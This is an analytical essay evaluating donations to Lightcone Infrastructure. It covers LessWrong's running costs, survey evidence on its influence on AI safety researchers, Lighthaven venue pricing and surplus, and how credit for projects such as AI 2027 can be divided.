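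Lightcone's work in 2025 gives a better idea of what development money buys. It spent about eight staff-months reorganising the site's code, a decision its staff disagreed about. At the roughly $233,000 a year Lightcone had budgeted per core employee, that comes to about $155,000. Pages now load faster, and AI coding agents have less trouble with the code, which should make later changes cheaper. A new front-page feed picks posts and comments for each reader, but Habryka isn't satisfied with it and thinks it shows too many old posts.

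The third large project gave moderators better tools, which cut the time they need to process each submission by about 40%. The amount of new content had more than tripled, and much of it broke the site's rules on AI-written text. If the number of submissions triples and each takes 40% less time, moderators still have 80% more work. Some development work is therefore needed just to keep the forum as good as it was.

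With more than $2 million, Lightcone would build language-model tools for LessWrong, expand its grantmaking infrastructure and communicate more with the public, possibly through video. It spent about two months on language-model tools in late 2024 and found a few good uses, but concluded that anything great would take a huge amount of work and soon be obsolete. Habryka thinks that better models have changed this. He may well be right, but a donation for these tools would fund an experiment, and LessWrong's past success is weak evidence that it will work.

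One donor who gave $3,000 to the late-2024 appeal called Lightcone a good opportunity. But the donor likewise thought that money beyond the roughly $3 million Lightcone then needed to avoid substantial downsizing would probably do less good than some alternatives.

### Whether LessWrong could cost less

Lightcone reprinted Mikhail Samin's recommendation against donating. He thinks that running, moderating and even improving LessWrong shouldn't take many hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, given help from the community and perhaps from engineers in countries with lower salaries, though he says he could be wrong. Another critic wrote that a website of this size could run on a tenth or even a hundredth of the cost.

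Habryka replied that he knows of no comparable platform that runs so cheaply. Installing ready-made forum software and skipping the moderation generally fails, he wrote. Internet forums have been declining for decades, and LessWrong has to compete for writers with social media companies that have far more money.

Lightcone's budgets suggest that the two sides are estimating the cost of different things. LessWrong costs more than $1 million a year, and an earlier budget put web hosting, software licences and similar expenses for the whole organisation at only $100,000. Nearly all the rest pays for staff. A tenth of the current budget would cover the servers but not anyone to moderate the site. Ngo's proposal to have one or two people maintain it is more realistic. Two employees at $233,000 each, plus $100,000 for software, would cost about $570,000, a little over half of what LessWrong costs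 now.

The cheaper version of the site might not stay as good, especially with so much AI-written text arriving. Donors can't simply choose it, because Habryka doesn't want to run it. Someone else would have to take over the site and persuade its writers to stay.

Lightcone's salaries have also drawn criticism. A commenter on the late-2024 appeal pointed to the $1.4 million (including payroll costs) budgeted for six core staff and suggested halving their pay while the organisation was in danger. Habryka said that the average salary was about $190,000 and the median about $160,000, with one salary of about $300,000 pulling up the average. Lightcone aims to pay 70% of what its staff could earn in industry, but by December 2025 pay had fallen below that because it had gone so long without a rise.

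Halving pay would save at most $700,000 a year, and only if everybody stayed for about 35% of what they could earn elsewhere. Losing even two of the six could outweigh the savings. But the staff's skills also strengthen the other side's case, because if these people would otherwise do good research or policy work, running Lightcone means giving up that work as well as paying their salaries.

### Several projects in one donation

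Donors to Lightcone disagree about which of its projects they want to fund. One commenter would recommend Lighthaven without hesitation, but doubted that LessWrong was better than separate blogs and thought other organisations could easily replace the grantmaking software. Another valued LessWrong but gave only $500, partly because they believed most of the money would go to Lighthaven. Both wanted Lightcone to separate its projects so that people could fund the one they preferred.

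The second donor was wrong about a normal year but nearly right about 2025. Lighthaven's operating loss and late interest payment took $1.4 million of the $3.1 million donors gave, or 45%. Without the late payment, the venue's share would have been 19%. The donor doubled the gift after Habryka explained that Lighthaven was close to covering its costs.

The $1.7 million for everything else is harder to break down because the same few people work on most of it. In late 2024 Habryka guessed that LessWrong would take about 65% of their time in the coming year, but warned that new projects could change this drastically. In 2025 they also built websites for *AI 2027* and for *Deciding to Win*, a report on reforming the Democratic Party. The clients for *Deciding to Win* paid the market rate. The *AI 2027* team paid around $100,000, which was less than Lightcone spent on salaries for the job, so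 Lightcone's donors covered the rest.

Restricting a gift to one project wouldn't help much, as Habryka acknowledges. Suppose Lightcone plans to spend $1 million on LessWrong and supporters give $300,000 for LessWrong alone. Lightcone can spend that $300,000 on LessWrong and move $300,000 of unrestricted money elsewhere, leaving LessWrong's budget at $1 million. The restriction would change the budget only if restricted gifts exceeded $1 million, which Habryka thinks is very unlikely.

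He compares the situation to buying shares in Google to invest in DeepMind, its AI laboratory, which isn't for sale separately. He argues that organisations benefit from being able to move people and money between projects, and he won't rule out starting new ones. He says donors' opinions influence him, so a note explaining the donor's priorities may achieve more than a formal restriction.

The flexibility let a team of web developers build Lighthaven, but it also means that trouble in one project can threaten the others. The mortgage interest is due whether or not the rooms are full, so a bad year for the venue could bring down the forum, which has no debts of its own. The forum also needs donations every year, while the venue nearly pays for itself, and a failed fundraising appeal would force Lightcone to sell Lighthaven.

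Bundling matters most to a donor who likes only one of the projects when Lightcone is near the survival line, because the gift then helps to save all of them or none. In the earlier example, a donor who thinks LessWrong provides $3 million of the $5 million benefit, and that the rest of Lightcone's work is worthless, should multiply the 2.5% chance by $3 million. The gift is then worth about $75,000 of research instead of $125,000, before any extras. Above the line, this donor should look at what Lightcone plans to add. Most of the projects on its latest list aren't improvements to LessWrong.

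## Ask researchers what helped them

Asking people who now work in AI safety is one way to find out what LessWrong has done for the field. Open Philanthropy did this in 2020 and again in 2023, mainly to judge its own grants. Both surveys are now old, but Lightcone still uses them to compare itself with other organisations.

### From answers to dollars

For its 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy asked advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people they expected to have especially valuable careers. The rough test was whether an adviser would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to stop the person from being shut out of the field. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied. Each received $200, and most probably spent about three hours on the answers.

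Respondents first described, without a list to choose from, what had most increased the good they expected to do, and picked the four most important factors. They then rated 34 named organisations, writings and discussion platforms. Rose explains that "slightly helped" added one point, "helped" three and "helped a lot" ten, while the three matching "hindered" answers subtracted the same amounts. Respondents could choose "helped a lot" for at most three items.

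Advisers also gave each respondent a weight for the expected value of their career, so that one person with a weight of 100 counted as much as two with 50. One adviser assigned weights to all the respondents, often without knowing them, and others changed the weights they disagreed with. Open Philanthropy averaged the advisers' weights, multiplied each rating by the respondent's weight and added up the points for each organisation. Dividing an organisation's cost by its total points gives its cost per point.

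Suppose three people rate a forum that cost $50,000. One with a weight of 100 says it helped a lot (1,000 points), one with a weight of 20 says it helped (60 points), and one with a weight of 10 says it slightly hindered them (minus 10 points). The total is 1,050 points, so the forum cost about $48 per point. If the advisers had given the first person a weight of 50, it would have cost about $91 per point.

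With 217 respondents, a single weight matters much less. When Open Philanthropy left out everyone with a weight of 25 or below, about 30% of the group, the main results barely changed. The high weights had more effect. OpenAI scored much better with weights than without, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. A donor who thinks jobs at OpenAI did little good would want different weights.

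### The 2020 results

Several of the organisations belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Open Philanthropy's public account doesn't adjust for cost, so the prices below come from Lightcone Infrastructure.

| Organisation | What it does | Cost per weighted impact point |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | Summer programme for talented teenagers | $9 |
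| LessWrong 2.0 | The forum since its 2017 relaunch | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours | Career advice | $88 |
| CEA and the EA Forum | Conferences, support for local groups and a forum for effective altruists | $223 |
| CFAR | Workshops on reasoning | $273 |

Second place is less impressive than it sounds, because the table is incomplete. Open Philanthropy included organisations partly according to whether their budgets were easy to find, and Lightcone removed one at that organisation's request. (It had ranked below LessWrong.)

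LessWrong did well here largely because it was cheap. Before any adjustment for cost, Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* put it in a second tier of influences, which looked strong on some measures and weaker on others. The first tier included 80,000 Hours, CEA, local and university groups, and Yudkowsky's writing. No influence received more than 10% of the points, so it would be wrong to treat any one of them as the source of most of the field's talent.

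The five organisations in the table all do infrastructure or field-building, so a donor can use the prices to choose among them, but not to decide whether a forum is better value than a research group. The prices are also averages over past spending, and additional funding may achieve less per dollar.

### Recomputing Lightcone's table

Open Philanthropy received about 350 responses to its 2023 survey. It shared counts, rounded to the nearest five, of how many respondents put each item from a list in their top four. Habryka divided those counts by what each organisation had spent between 2020 and early 2023, while calling this "definitely an abuse of numbers". He didn't say exactly how many years of spending he used, but readers can infer this from his yearly budget figures.

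| Organisation | Mentions | Yearly budget | Published mentions per $1 million | Years that reproduce it | Mentions per $1 million over 3.25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 55 | $2.3 million | 6.8 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | $6 million | 6.4 | 3.25 | 6.4 |
| University groups | 90 | $5 million | 5.0 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| EAG conferences | 70 | $6 million | 3.6 | 3.25 | 3.6 |

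No single period reproduces all four published figures. Habryka may have used more exact budgets than the ones he printed. The inconsistency reduces Lightcone's lead over 80,000 Hours, which is 6% in the published table and 15% with the same period for every organisation.

Even the larger lead is fragile. Lightcone would drop to second place if it lost eight of its 55 mentions, or if it spent a little over $2.6 million a year instead of $2.3 million. The lower figure excludes the construction of Lighthaven, which is reasonable because the venue hadn't yet influenced anyone. But Lightcone was spending $8 million a year before it shrank in 2023, so the ranking depends heavily on which costs count as construction. University groups would come first if they cost $3.7 million a year, about a quarter less than Habryka's rough estimate.

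Habryka concludes only that Lightcone is competitive with the best programmes on this narrow measure, and he calls the case for ranking it first "kind of unstable".

### Answers without a list

Changing the question moves the ranking much further. In the same 2023 survey, Open Philanthropy asked people to name their four most important influences without showing them a list. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a 2026 post by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, gives the counts from 329 people. University groups got only eight fewer mentions than on the list question. Lightcone fell from 55 mentions to 15, and 12 of those 15 were for LessWrong.

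| Organisation | Mentions without a list | Per $1 million, without a list | Per $1 million, from a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 15 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| EAG conferences | 38 | 1.9 | 3.6 |

Both columns of rates use Habryka's budgets and a period of 3.25 years. When respondents weren't given a list, Lightcone is roughly level with the conferences and gets 40% as many mentions per dollar as university groups. It got only 15 mentions, so a slightly different set of respondents could easily have produced 10 or 20, but even 20 would leave it behind 80,000 Hours. Rose wasn't much worried about sample size in the Lightcone estimates, which is reasonable for the 55 mentions but less reasonable for the 15.

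Rose had seen the same problem in 2020 and was more suspicious of answers from a list. People asked whether an organisation helped them may instead answer whether they like it. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when its name was on the list and 13th or 15th when it wasn't. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth contradicted themselves by naming one organisation, work or platform as a top factor and later ranking a different one above it.

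A list can also remind people of important help they had forgotten. A forum, for example, may help someone a little every week without ever providing a memorable turning point. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, wrote about AI both on LessWrong and as an academic philosopher. He found that a philosophy paper took ten times as long to write as a LessWrong post and then years to publish, while LessWrong readers replied quickly. This kind of help makes existing researchers more productive, but they may not think of it when asked what shaped their careers.

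Rose recommended giving the different measures about equal weight. To do that here, we can convert each organisation's rate on each question into a share of the four organisations' total, then average its two shares. University groups then get 32%, 80,000 Hours 28%, Lightcone 24% and the conferences 16%. Lightcone is not far behind the top two, which is respectable for a forum but gives a donor no reason to prefer it to university groups.

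### Who was missing

Open Philanthropy chose to survey people who were already doing well, so nearly all the answers are success stories. But leaving out the many LessWrong readers who never do anything for AI safety doesn't make the site look cheaper than it is, because Lightcone's budget already includes the cost of serving them.

How Open Philanthropy found respondents is a bigger problem for comparisons. Some of the 2020 advisers worked at organisations on the list. In 2023, some respondents came through field-building organisations, which can more easily find people who joined the field through a course or student group than people who read a website alone. This could make LessWrong look worse than it should, but a forum popular with the advisers' friends would look better. The 2020 response rate of about 90% doesn't reduce either bias, because both affect who was invited.

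The survey also misses people whom LessWrong drove away from AI safety, since anyone completely put off by the site was unlikely to be invited. Open Philanthropy asked for criticism, and negative ratings made up less than 10% of the points for all but a few influences. But the answers weren't anonymous to Open Philanthropy, which funds much of the field. Rose doubts that the method captures harm well.

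This may matter more for LessWrong than for others. In 2020, respondents were more often negative about organisations and writings associated with the rationalists, the community that grew up around LessWrong and its interest in clear reasoning. If, for every two people it helped, LessWrong drove away one who would otherwise have done just as much good, half its benefit would disappear. Its price per point would then rise from $46 to $92, slightly above that of 80,000 Hours. The comparison would be closer if 80,000 Hours had also driven people away.

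### What a mention proves

People can name an influence they didn't need. In 2020, Open Philanthropy asked whether another event would have had a similar effect, but it didn't adjust the points for the answers. The points measure how important an influence felt, and people are not very good at imagining how their lives would have gone without it.

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports what Neel Nanda, who now leads research at Google DeepMind, said had influenced him. At 14 he read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by Yudkowsky, and through it found LessWrong. He later took part in a summer programme and a student group at Cambridge, had a call with 80,000 Hours, and did three internships. Until the call he had expected to go into finance. Crediting each of these influences with his whole career would count that career many times.

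Nanda must have found LessWrong before Habryka's team relaunched it in 2017, since he finished a three-year degree in 2020. The 2020 survey separated the old site from the new one, but respondents may not remember which version helped them. If some of the 2023 mentions belong to the old site, the current team's budget is the wrong cost to compare them with.

Infrastructure can also lose credit because people often don't notice it. Lightcone used to give MATS free office space, but a researcher who says MATS changed their career probably won't mention Lightcone. The EA Forum has used LessWrong's software since 2019, but the forum's 11 mentions in 2023 were all credited to the EA Forum rather than LessWrong.

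The largest uncertainty of this kind concerns Yudkowsky's writing, which respondents were supposed to count separately from LessWrong. Respondents answering without a list mentioned it 37 times, three times as often as the site. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, read LessWrong at school, but when he ranked his influences he put Yudkowsky's novel fourth and mentioned the site only as something the novel had led him to. A survey limited to four answers would record Yudkowsky's influence on him but not LessWrong's.

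A donor could give LessWrong part of that credit for keeping the essays available and bringing them readers. With 28% of Yudkowsky's mentions, Lightcone would match 80,000 Hours on the question without a list, and with a little over 60% it would overtake university groups. A share over 60% is hard to justify, because Yudkowsky wrote many of the essays years before the current team arrived and people could read them on another website. Giving Lightcone 28% isn't absurd, but it is still generous for hosting work that was already famous.

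### Unpaid work

SPARC's cost of $9 per point excludes the time of the volunteers who do most of its work. If their unpaid hours were worth four times its budget, the full cost would be $45 per point, almost the same as LessWrong's. Donors can still benefit from this unpaid work, but only while the volunteers keep doing it, and the volunteers might otherwise be doing something just as useful.

LessWrong depends on unpaid work too. Between 2017 and 2024 its users wrote about 30,000 posts and 100,000 comments, or roughly 100 million words. If they wrote 500 words an hour and their time was worth $50 an hour, that labour was worth $10 million. If the site itself cost $1 million a year over those seven years, including the writers' time would raise its price per point from $46 to about $110. That is higher than the price per point for 80,000 Hours, before any adjustment for its own volunteers.

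This calculation overstates the cost because many posts have nothing to do with AI, and many writers enjoy the work or would have written the same thing elsewhere. Writing is also often part of doing research. But an alignment researcher who spends a day arguing in the comments gives up a day of other work, which Lightcone's accounts don't include.

### Whether the influence has lasted

Most of the effects people reported in 2020 happened between 2015 and 2018. The 2023 answers mainly cover 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* warns against treating these answers as current. Before 2023, many people came to AI safety through effective altruism, but newcomers now more often encounter it directly.

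Some programmes that few people mentioned in 2023 have since become much larger. Only six people named MATS unprompted that year. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS have grown about twentyfold in three years, and that safety research has become popular in ordinary computer science departments. A student can now find the subject through a supervisor without ever reading LessWrong.

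The growth in LessWrong's traffic and activity in 2025 doesn't justify scaling up the survey results. Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure suggests multiplying older estimates of the site's value by about 1.5 to account for this growth. But Open Philanthropy counted people who went on to do valuable work, and the extra visitors may be much less likely to do so than the readers of 2018. Hundreds or thousands of people now reach the site through language models every day. Even if the new readers are just as promising, most will take several years to show it.

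More recent evidence doesn't fill the gap. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the kinds of people they needed, but didn't ask what had influenced the people they already had. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* still cites the Coefficient Giving survey as evidence that field-building works.

Repeating the survey and paying 217 people $200 each would cost $43,400 plus staff time, or about 2% of what Lightcone needs for a year. In a new version, working researchers could report what they had used in the past twelve months and what they would have done without it. A donor would learn more about LessWrong's present value from those answers than from another list of what first drew people to the field.

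## Estimate what users would pay

Survey respondents don't have to pay the amounts they say they would. Lighthaven's clients have more at stake when they say what the venue is worth to them, because Lightcone uses their answers to set the price. LessWrong is free to read, so an estimate of what its readers would pay has to be based on prices from elsewhere, mainly advertising.

### How Lighthaven sets its prices

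Lightcone Infrastructure has negotiated with many of the organisations it already knew by the same rule. An organiser states their willingness to pay, w, for the event. Lightcone estimates its marginal cost, c, meaning the extra cost of hosting that event. The organiser pays the midpoint:

price = (c + w) / 2

Suppose a conference adds $20,000 to Lighthaven's costs. The organiser could rent a hotel for $25,000 and thinks Lighthaven is worth $15,000 more than the hotel, so w is $40,000. If the price is $30,000, the organiser gains $10,000, and Lighthaven has $10,000 left over for costs it would have anyway, such as mortgage interest.

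On average, organisers put w at about twice c. The price is then 1.5c, so the value is 4/3 of the price. Lightcone assumes that this ratio holds for all its events. It expected $3.1 million of event revenue in 2025 (slightly less than the total income in its accounts), which implies about $4.1 million of value, about $2.1 million of marginal cost and about $1.0 million of surplus for the organisers.

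Running the venue cost $3.6 million, so each dollar spent there produced about $1.15 of value. This is the right figure for judging whether Lighthaven should exist, because it counts organisers' payments as a cost too. Donors paid only about $0.4 million, while organisers got value worth $1.0 million more than they paid. That is about $2.60 of surplus per donated dollar, which is the better figure for a donor deciding whether to cover the shortfall, provided the venue would close without the money. Lightcone says past donations had a multiplier of at least 1.33, but that is the value per dollar of revenue, so it isn't the right figure for either question.

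Everything here depends on the ratio of w to c:

| w divided by c | Value to organisers | Value per dollar of running cost | Surplus | Surplus per donated dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | $3.4 million | $0.96 | $0.3 million | $0.86 |
| 1.5 | $3.7 million | $1.03 | $0.6 million | $1.55 |
| 2 (Lightcone's figure) | $4.1 million | $1.15 | $1.0 million | $2.58 |
| 3 | $4.7 million | $1.29 | $1.6 million | $3.88 |

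If w is less than about 1.4 times c, the venue is worth less than it costs to run. If w is less than about 1.3 times c, the surplus doesn't cover even the donors' share of the cost.

Organisers have a reason to understate w, because naming a figure $1,000 lower saves them $500. If those who said "twice" actually valued the venue at 2.5 times its marginal cost, the true value would be about $5.2 million. Many organisers raised their estimates after their events, and Lightcone concludes that its total is too low. That may be right, though raising an estimate after the event didn't increase an organiser's bill, as giving a higher figure beforehand would have.

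The bigger risk is applying the ratio to everyone. Lightcone got the ratio from organisations it already had a relationship with. A company with no such ties can choose among many hotels, and may value Lighthaven at little more than it pays.

### Who gets the benefit of a donation

Lighthaven's clients value the venue above its cost, but it still needs donations because of its pricing rule. In 2025 clients paid enough to cover the $2.1 million of marginal cost, plus another $1.0 million. The remaining costs, mostly mortgage interest, were about $1.5 million. Lighthaven could have covered these in full by keeping nearly three-quarters of the gain from each event instead of half.

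A commenter on the late-2024 appeal suggested going further and charging regular clients almost the most they would pay, since they would lose their surplus anyway if Lighthaven closed. But organisers would probably stop saying honestly what they would pay if Lightcone then charged them nearly that much. A smaller increase seems reasonable, and Lightcone wrote at the time that it expected to raise prices. Until it closes the gap, donations to Lighthaven in effect give a discount to the organisations that meet there.

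Many of those organisations spend donated money. A training programme that would pay $40,000 for a week at Lighthaven would pay it out of its grants, so a dollar of surplus is worth as much as a dollar given directly to the programme. If a donor thinks giving these organisations a dollar does as much good as 50 cents of research, the $2.60 falls to $1.30. It falls to $1, the break-even point, at 39 cents.

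The same threshold applies to a donor who thinks some events are useful and the rest are worthless. Lighthaven hosts programmes for AI safety researchers, but also LessOnline, a festival for bloggers that drew more than 600 people in 2025. The subsidy breaks even if 39% of the surplus goes to events the donor would have funded at full price.

Willingness to pay also leaves out what the money tied up in the building could earn elsewhere. Suppose the campus would sell for $20 million and the money could earn 7% a year. Keeping the property would then cost $1.4 million a year, which is $0.4 million more than the mortgage interest in the accounts. Counting that difference would cut the venue's advantage over its running cost from $0.5 million to $0.1 million. This doesn't change what donors pay each year, but it matters if the proceeds of a sale would go to AI safety.

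The estimate also leaves out some benefits, because an organiser has little reason to pay for a chance meeting that helps someone else's organisation. Habryka guesses that 1% of the thousand most important conversations in the Bay Area over the previous year took place at Lighthaven events. That would be ten conversations, at a cost to donors of about $40,000 each. Nobody can check his guess, but if even one of those conversations changed a major decision at an AI company, the organisers' surplus is a poor measure of the venue's benefits.

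### When the largest client leaves

MATS is moving its summer programme out of Lighthaven. If MATS was an average client, the $1.2 million it paid in 2025 covered about $0.8 million of marginal cost, and it valued the venue at $1.6 million, $0.4 million more than it paid. That surplus equals the whole donor subsidy, so a donor who valued Lighthaven only for its use by MATS would have broken even that year.

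The move is a rare chance to compare the value a client implicitly reported with its behaviour. An organisation that gains $0.4 million a year from a venue shouldn't leave unless something has changed. Here, far more people now apply to MATS, and a programme that can fill a building for months may find it cheaper to have its own. Alternatively, MATS may never have valued Lighthaven at twice the marginal cost. This would fit the higher daily rates that most other clients pay, since the rule gives low prices to clients with a low w.

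Growth seems the likelier reason. Even so, a surplus that Lightcone estimated from its 2024 prices had disappeared for its largest client's main programme within about two years. The rest of the surplus depends on who takes the rooms. The table treats everything MATS paid as lost and assumes that any new clients are average.

| Share of MATS's bookings replaced | Organisers' surplus | Donor subsidy | Surplus per donated dollar |
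|---|---|---|---|
| All | $1.0 million | $0.4 million | $2.58 |
| Half | $0.8 million | $0.6 million | $1.39 |
| None | $0.6 million | $0.8 million | $0.79 |

The share of its costs that Lighthaven covers also depends heavily on how full it is. Before it had been open a year, it covered 70% of its costs with about 45% of its capacity in use, according to Lightcone Infrastructure. In 2025, its busiest year, it covered almost 90%.

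If Habryka's forecast is right, new clients will more than replace the income, so donors would pay less. But some of the surplus that went to young AI safety researchers may then go to companies whose events have nothing to do with the field, which would reduce the benefit donors get.

### What advertisers would pay for LessWrong's readers

Habryka based his estimate for the forum on about 20 million page views a year, 3 million users and 12 million minutes of reading. Lightcone Infrastructure compares that traffic with what advertisers pay and with what social media companies earn from their users.

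| Comparison | Assumption | Yearly value |
|---|---|---|
| Sell ads on the pages | $2 per 1,000 views | $40,000 |
| Sell ads at YouTube's rates | $15 per 1,000 ads, one ad every six minutes | $30,000, or up to $90,000 with sponsorship |
| Earn as much per active user as Reddit | 3,000 to 30,000 active users | $75,000 to $750,000 |
| Earn as much per active user as Facebook | The same | $600,000 to $6 million |
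| Buy the attention with video ads | $0.30 per 30-second view | $4 million |
| Buy the visits with clickable ads | $2 per click | $40 million |

Buying the visits would cost a thousand times what LessWrong could earn by showing ads to the same people. Both prices come from the same market, where an advertiser pays about $2 to appear beside an article 1,000 times, or about $2 for one person who stops reading and clicks. The prices are consistent if about one view in a thousand leads to a click. LessWrong could sell advertisers only the spare attention of people who came to read something else, whereas to buy visits it would have to pay for showing ads to all the people who ignored them.

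LessWrong could actually collect the $40,000, but the site costs $1 million or more each year, so ads can't replace donations. The $40,000 is also a poor guide to what readers get from the site, because people pay nothing for many things they value.

The $40 million is less believable. Replacement cost is evidence of value only if somebody would pay it, and nobody has offered to buy 20 million visits to LessWrong. The calculation also charges $2 for every page, although the average user looked at nearly seven. Bringing each of the 3 million users to the site once would cost $6 million. (The $4 million figure has the opposite problem. It roughly matches one 30-second ad per minute of reading. Two ads per minute, which would fill the time, would cost $7.2 million.)

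Averages are misleading here. Twelve million minutes a year shared among 3 million people is four minutes each. Someone who glances at one post and leaves probably isn't worth $2 to AI safety, while a researcher who reads the site every day may be worth thousands of dollars.

It is more useful to divide the budget by the number of active users. A budget of $1 million is about $33 a year for each of 30,000 active users, or $333 for each of 3,000. A researcher who relies on the site could easily value it at that much, and some users clearly value it at far more. The donor who gave $3,000 tried to choose an amount that would keep LessWrong reasonably well funded if all its users followed the same policy. About 330 such gifts would cover the site's costs. One member of the couple who gave $10,000 out of gratitude wrote that the personal benefit alone had been worth "way more than $10k".

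These are some of the site's most satisfied users, so we can't assume the thousands of others value it as much. What they say LessWrong is worth to them also includes enjoyment and useful advice on unrelated subjects. Still, a few hundred people who would each pay $3,000 is an easier standard to meet than 20 million purchased clicks, and Lightcone could find out whether those people exist by asking its regular users.

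### Putting a price on *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the scenario whose website Lightcone built, drew about 5 million users and 10 million page views in 2025. Habryka thinks another 100 million people may have read or watched something about it. The project cost roughly $750,000, including the work of both Lightcone and the AI Futures team, which wrote the scenario. Lightcone Infrastructure offers several benchmarks for its value, all of which assume that the attention did good. The last two columns show each benchmark divided by the competing estimates of how much credit Lightcone deserves.

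| Benchmark | Whole project | Lightcone's part at 30% | Lightcone's part at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from ads on the site | $20,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| Income from ads, counting videos and news stories | $200,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Yearly budget of 80,000 Hours | $15 million | $4.5 million | $2.25 million |
| Cost of buying 10 million clicks | $20 million | $6 million | $3 million |
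| Budget of a large think tank | $100 million | $30 million | $15 million |

The comparison with 80,000 Hours is the most interesting because its measure is closer to how the field itself judges success. 80,000 Hours judges its cost-effectiveness mainly by how many hours people spend with its material. It counted 578,733 hours in its latest report, and the *AI 2027* site had already recorded 745,423 by the time of Lightcone's appeal. Habryka reasons that anyone who thinks 80,000 Hours is worth its $15 million budget should have been willing to spend at least that much on *AI 2027*.

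On these numbers, an hour of attention costs about $26 at 80,000 Hours and $1 at *AI 2027*. This probably overstates the gap, because some of 80,000 Hours' budget pays for individual advice, such as the call that led Neel Nanda away from finance. If half of the budget pays for things other than content, each hour costs $13, and at that rate the *AI 2027* hours are worth about $9.7 million. An hour with a career guide may also have more effect than an hour with a scenario, because many of the guide's readers are about to choose a job.

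The two totals also overlap somewhat. A large portion of the hours in the 80,000 Hours report came from its own video about *AI 2027*. This supports Habryka's view that 80,000 Hours considers the scenario worth people's time, but it makes the organisation a less independent comparison.

The think-tank figure comes from a thought experiment. Habryka would trade all the public work of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which cost Open Philanthropy about $100 million, for the reach of *AI 2027*. Someone could agree to that trade without thinking *AI 2027* was worth $100 million. Dickens, who has a low opinion of the center's research, might trade it for far less.

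The US Vice President read *AI 2027*, and a commenter on Lightcone Infrastructure's appeal suggested asking what political groups would pay to have the Vice President read a document and speak well of it. The commenter thought the answer would be closer to the think-tank figure than to the price of ads. This seems a sensible approach for a document meant to influence governments, since one such reader may matter more than the next million. But a donor can calculate almost nothing from it, because nobody publishes a price for that kind of access.

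The *AI 2027* team paid Lightcone roughly $100,000 for its website, so the website was worth at least that much to the team. This is the only one of these figures that anyone has paid.

### Dividing the credit

Habryka gives Lightcone about 30% of the credit for *AI 2027* and the rest to the AI Futures team and the blogger Scott Alexander. They put Lightcone's share nearer 15%. On the 80,000 Hours benchmark, even the lower share is worth $2.25 million, slightly more than Lightcone needed from donors for 2026.

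Neither side can measure its share, which also depends on the rule for dividing credit. Suppose the scenario would have reached 4 million views as a plain document and reached 10 million with Lightcone's design. Lightcone was then necessary for 6 million views, or 60% of the total. The authors were necessary for all 10 million, because without them there would have been nothing to put on the website. The shares add up to 160%, so a donor to Lightcone and a donor to the authors could together claim 16 million views from a project that had 10 million.

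Economists often avoid this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. It imagines the contributors joining one at a time and averages what each one adds over every possible order:

| Order | Added by the authors | Added by Lightcone |
|---|---|---|
| Authors first, then Lightcone | 4 million | 6 million |
| Lightcone first, then authors | 10 million | 0 |
| Average | 7 million (70%) | 3 million (30%) |

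The shares now add up to 100%. Under this rule, Habryka's 30% means the website was responsible for 60% of the scenario's reach, while 15% means it was responsible for 30% and a plain document would have reached 7 million views. This disagreement is more concrete, and people who have launched similar reports with and without a good website could give an informed opinion on it.

The right rule depends on the decision. A donor considering Lightcone alone should count the full 60%, because that is what would be lost without it. A donor adding up the achievements of several organisations, or comparing totals, needs shares that sum to no more than 100%.

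Habryka's estimates don't seem to follow one rule. He thinks Lightcone increased the impact of *Deciding to Win*, the report on reforming the Democratic Party, by 60% to 70%, and that it "naively" deserves about 35% of the credit. If so, 38% to 41% of the final impact would have been lost without Lightcone. Lightcone's Shapley value would be half of that, or about 20%. His 35% is close to the full loss, and by the same method the report's writers would get 100%. He also gives Lightcone about 7% of the credit for the impact of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book about the dangers of AI for which it made the website and marketing materials.

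After *AI 2027* came out, many other teams asked Lightcone for similar websites, and *Deciding to Win* paid the market rate. This is good evidence that Lightcone's design work is valuable, but it also weakens the case for subsidising that work, since a donor has little reason to pay for a website that the client would buy anyway.

### How the S-Process divides money

A small example shows how the S-Process turns evaluators' opinions into grants. Suppose an evaluator values the first dollar for project Alpha at 10 and the first dollar for project Beta at 6, and thinks the value of a project's next dollar falls by 1 for every $10,000 it receives. The program always gives the next dollar to the project where it is worth most. If it has $100,000 to give away, Alpha gets the first $40,000, which brings the value of its next dollar down to 6, the same as Beta's. The two projects then split the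 remaining $60,000 equally, so Alpha ends up with $70,000 and Beta with $30,000, and the next dollar is worth 3 at either of them.

Funders rate the evaluators in a similar way. A funder might trust Alice with the first $1 million and then divide the rest between Alice and Bob.

When several funders like the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Say one funder with $3 million wants to give a project up to $100,000, and another with $1 million wants to give up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, with the larger funder paying $75,000 and the smaller one $25,000. The smaller funder pays the last $50,000 alone. This rule addresses a common problem in philanthropy. As Lightcone Commons explains, every donor would prefer to go last, because if others pay for a project first, that donor has more money left for things no one else cares about.

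### Whether it improved the grants

One S-Process round organised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund came to $21.29 million, including $9.62 million recommended through Lightspeed Grants, which Lightcone ran. If Habryka is right that the process made the $100 million or more given through it at least 20% to 30% more effective, it did as much good as another $20 million to $30 million of grants. Spread over about five years, that is $4 million to $6 million a year, two or three times what all of Lightcone now needs from donors. Lightcone deserves only part of the credit, because it built the software with the fund, the researcher Andrew Critch and others.

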